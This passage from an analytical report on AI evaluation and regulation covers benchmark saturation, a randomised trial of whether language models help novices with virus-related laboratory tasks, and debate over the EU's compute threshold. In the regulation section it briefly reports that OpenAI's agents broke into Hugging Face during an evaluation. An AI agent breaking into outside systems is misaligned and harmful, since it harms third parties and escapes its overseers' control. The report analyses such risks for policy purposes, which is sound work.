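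Some capability tests no longer separate the strongest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that the model had saturated the company's cyber evaluations, solving nearly all of the Cybench exercises when allowed repeated attempts, which leaves almost no room for a later model to score higher. The mathematics benchmark used by Zhang and colleagues is close to the same point. If a 13-billion-parameter model can score 94%, a model a hundred times larger can score at most six points higher. MMLU-Pro still separated small models from large ones in their data, so tests of different abilities saturate at different times.

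Evaluators can respond by writing harder tests or by replacing pass results with graded ones, such as how long a model takes or how often it succeeds. Either change lets them rank models again, but choosing a new cut-off also requires knowing how test results relate to harm outside the test.

### A laboratory trial with novices

One randomised trial has tested whether models that score highly in biology give practical help to people with little laboratory experience. Leading models of 2025 had already beaten expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) by the research group Active Site, ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. The organisers randomly assigned about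 half of them to use language models, while the others had only the internet.

Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, though someone who had read only the written test scores might have expected them to.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. With nine successes in total, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate. The organisers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly on any. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks,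 the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with a model, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The developers' two precautionary decisions in 2025 may have been false alarms, since novices with models completed the sequence no more often than those without them. But the interval is also consistent with the meaningful help that the companies said they could not rule out. The trial studied law-abiding volunteers working for a limited time, and a determined group might learn to use a model better. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training, although Anthropic's main worry about Mythos 5 was well-resourced attackers.

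The trial's age is its most serious limit. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and by early October 2026 nobody had published a similar trial with newer ones. When a trial takes a summer to run and months to analyse, developers will always have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are ready. The results can still show whether a written test overstates practical help, and by how much. Evaluators could use that to interpret later models' scores on the same test, but they would need at least two trials with models of different ability to see whether the success rate rises with the score.

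### Fixed lines and reassessment in regulation

A company planning a training run can work out in advance whether it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can budget for compliance, and a court can later check whether it broke the rule. If officials instead judged each model case by case on the latest evidence, a provider might learn only after release that it owed the Commission a risk assessment, and would have good grounds to contest the decision. Bertuzzi describes the delayed update as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability.

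Reassessing models fits the facts better than applying a fixed rule. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents have occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed. None of those questions depends on the exact amount of compute. A regulator limited to the fixed rule would have classified the models the same way before and after the incident.

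Moving the compute threshold can't solve both problems with the fixed rule. According to a remark quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models are probably above the threshold, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute. The first problem is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10²⁶, which some governments and experts might accept, would reduce false alarms but increase misses. The fault is in compute as an indicator, so by moving the threshold a regulator can only choose which error to make less often.

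A relative threshold would update automatically but would be somewhat less predictable. A company that starts a training run today doesn't know how large its rivals' models will be when it finishes, and may not know how large they are now. Kumar and Manning also point out that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position near the frontier. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a competitor trains a larger one. The opposite view is that society adapts, for example by fixing the software flaws that older models can find. The European Commission gives this as one of its reasons for letting the category change.

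The Commission could update the threshold on a published schedule and keep most of its predictability. Each January, for example, it might use a preset formula to announce the threshold for training runs begun that year. Erben and colleagues propose regular review periods along with continuing assessment by expert groups. A formula would also leave less room for lobbying, which matters because France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to benefit their own firms. The Commission could still designate individual models to address the DeepSeek problem. This combination seems better than either a permanent threshold or a fresh judgement about every model, but it only works if the Commission actually uses its power to designate.

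Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to tell when a threshold needs review. If a new training method raises what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, more than 2% of new models will score above the fitted curve. A regulator could re-examine the threshold when that share reaches, say, 5% in a large enough sample. This check would have detected the change in mathematics, but not a model whose ability came from tools added after testing.

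### The missing hit and false-alarm table

Finley's tornado forecasts were easy to score because people usually noticed whether a tornado came. To score the 10²⁵ rule, a tester would need evidence, independent of compute, of which models can cause serious harm.

| | Can cause serious harm | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | A few cyber incidents, with no full count | No confirmed cases |
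| Below 10²⁵ FLOP | Empty | Thousands of models presumed harmless, few tested |

Only the row totals are known, even roughly. By mid-2025, at least 33 models were above the line and several thousand were below it. The top left cell has some entries. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were presumably above the line, though OpenAI's incident shows only what they did during one evaluation, not how much damage a criminal could do with them. The top right cell has no entries, because showing that a model can't help anyone cause harm is so difficult that developers often don't try. An absence of harm doesn't put a model in that cell either, since safeguards may have prevented the harm.

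The bottom row matters most for judging a first filter, and it has the least data. No known catastrophe has come from a small model, but evaluators concentrate on the largest models, so they could miss a dangerous small one. Without the missing data, nobody can calculate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or an AUC for the threshold.

The same table for the developers' frameworks would have even fewer entries. For biology, the novice trial tentatively places some models in the top right cell, but the interval is wide enough that they could belong on the left. For cybersecurity, companies could test models they classified as below High with the same effort and tools they use for models above that threshold. Publishing both sets of results would show whether the classification depends on anything other than release date.

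A regulator could begin to fill in the bottom row by testing a random sample of models below the line. If it tested 60 and found none with a dangerous capability, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such models have one. Among 1,000 models below the line, almost 50 could still have a dangerous capability. A better design would oversample the models most likely to have one, such as those distilled from leading models and small models with heavy reasoning training, and then weight the results to represent the whole group.
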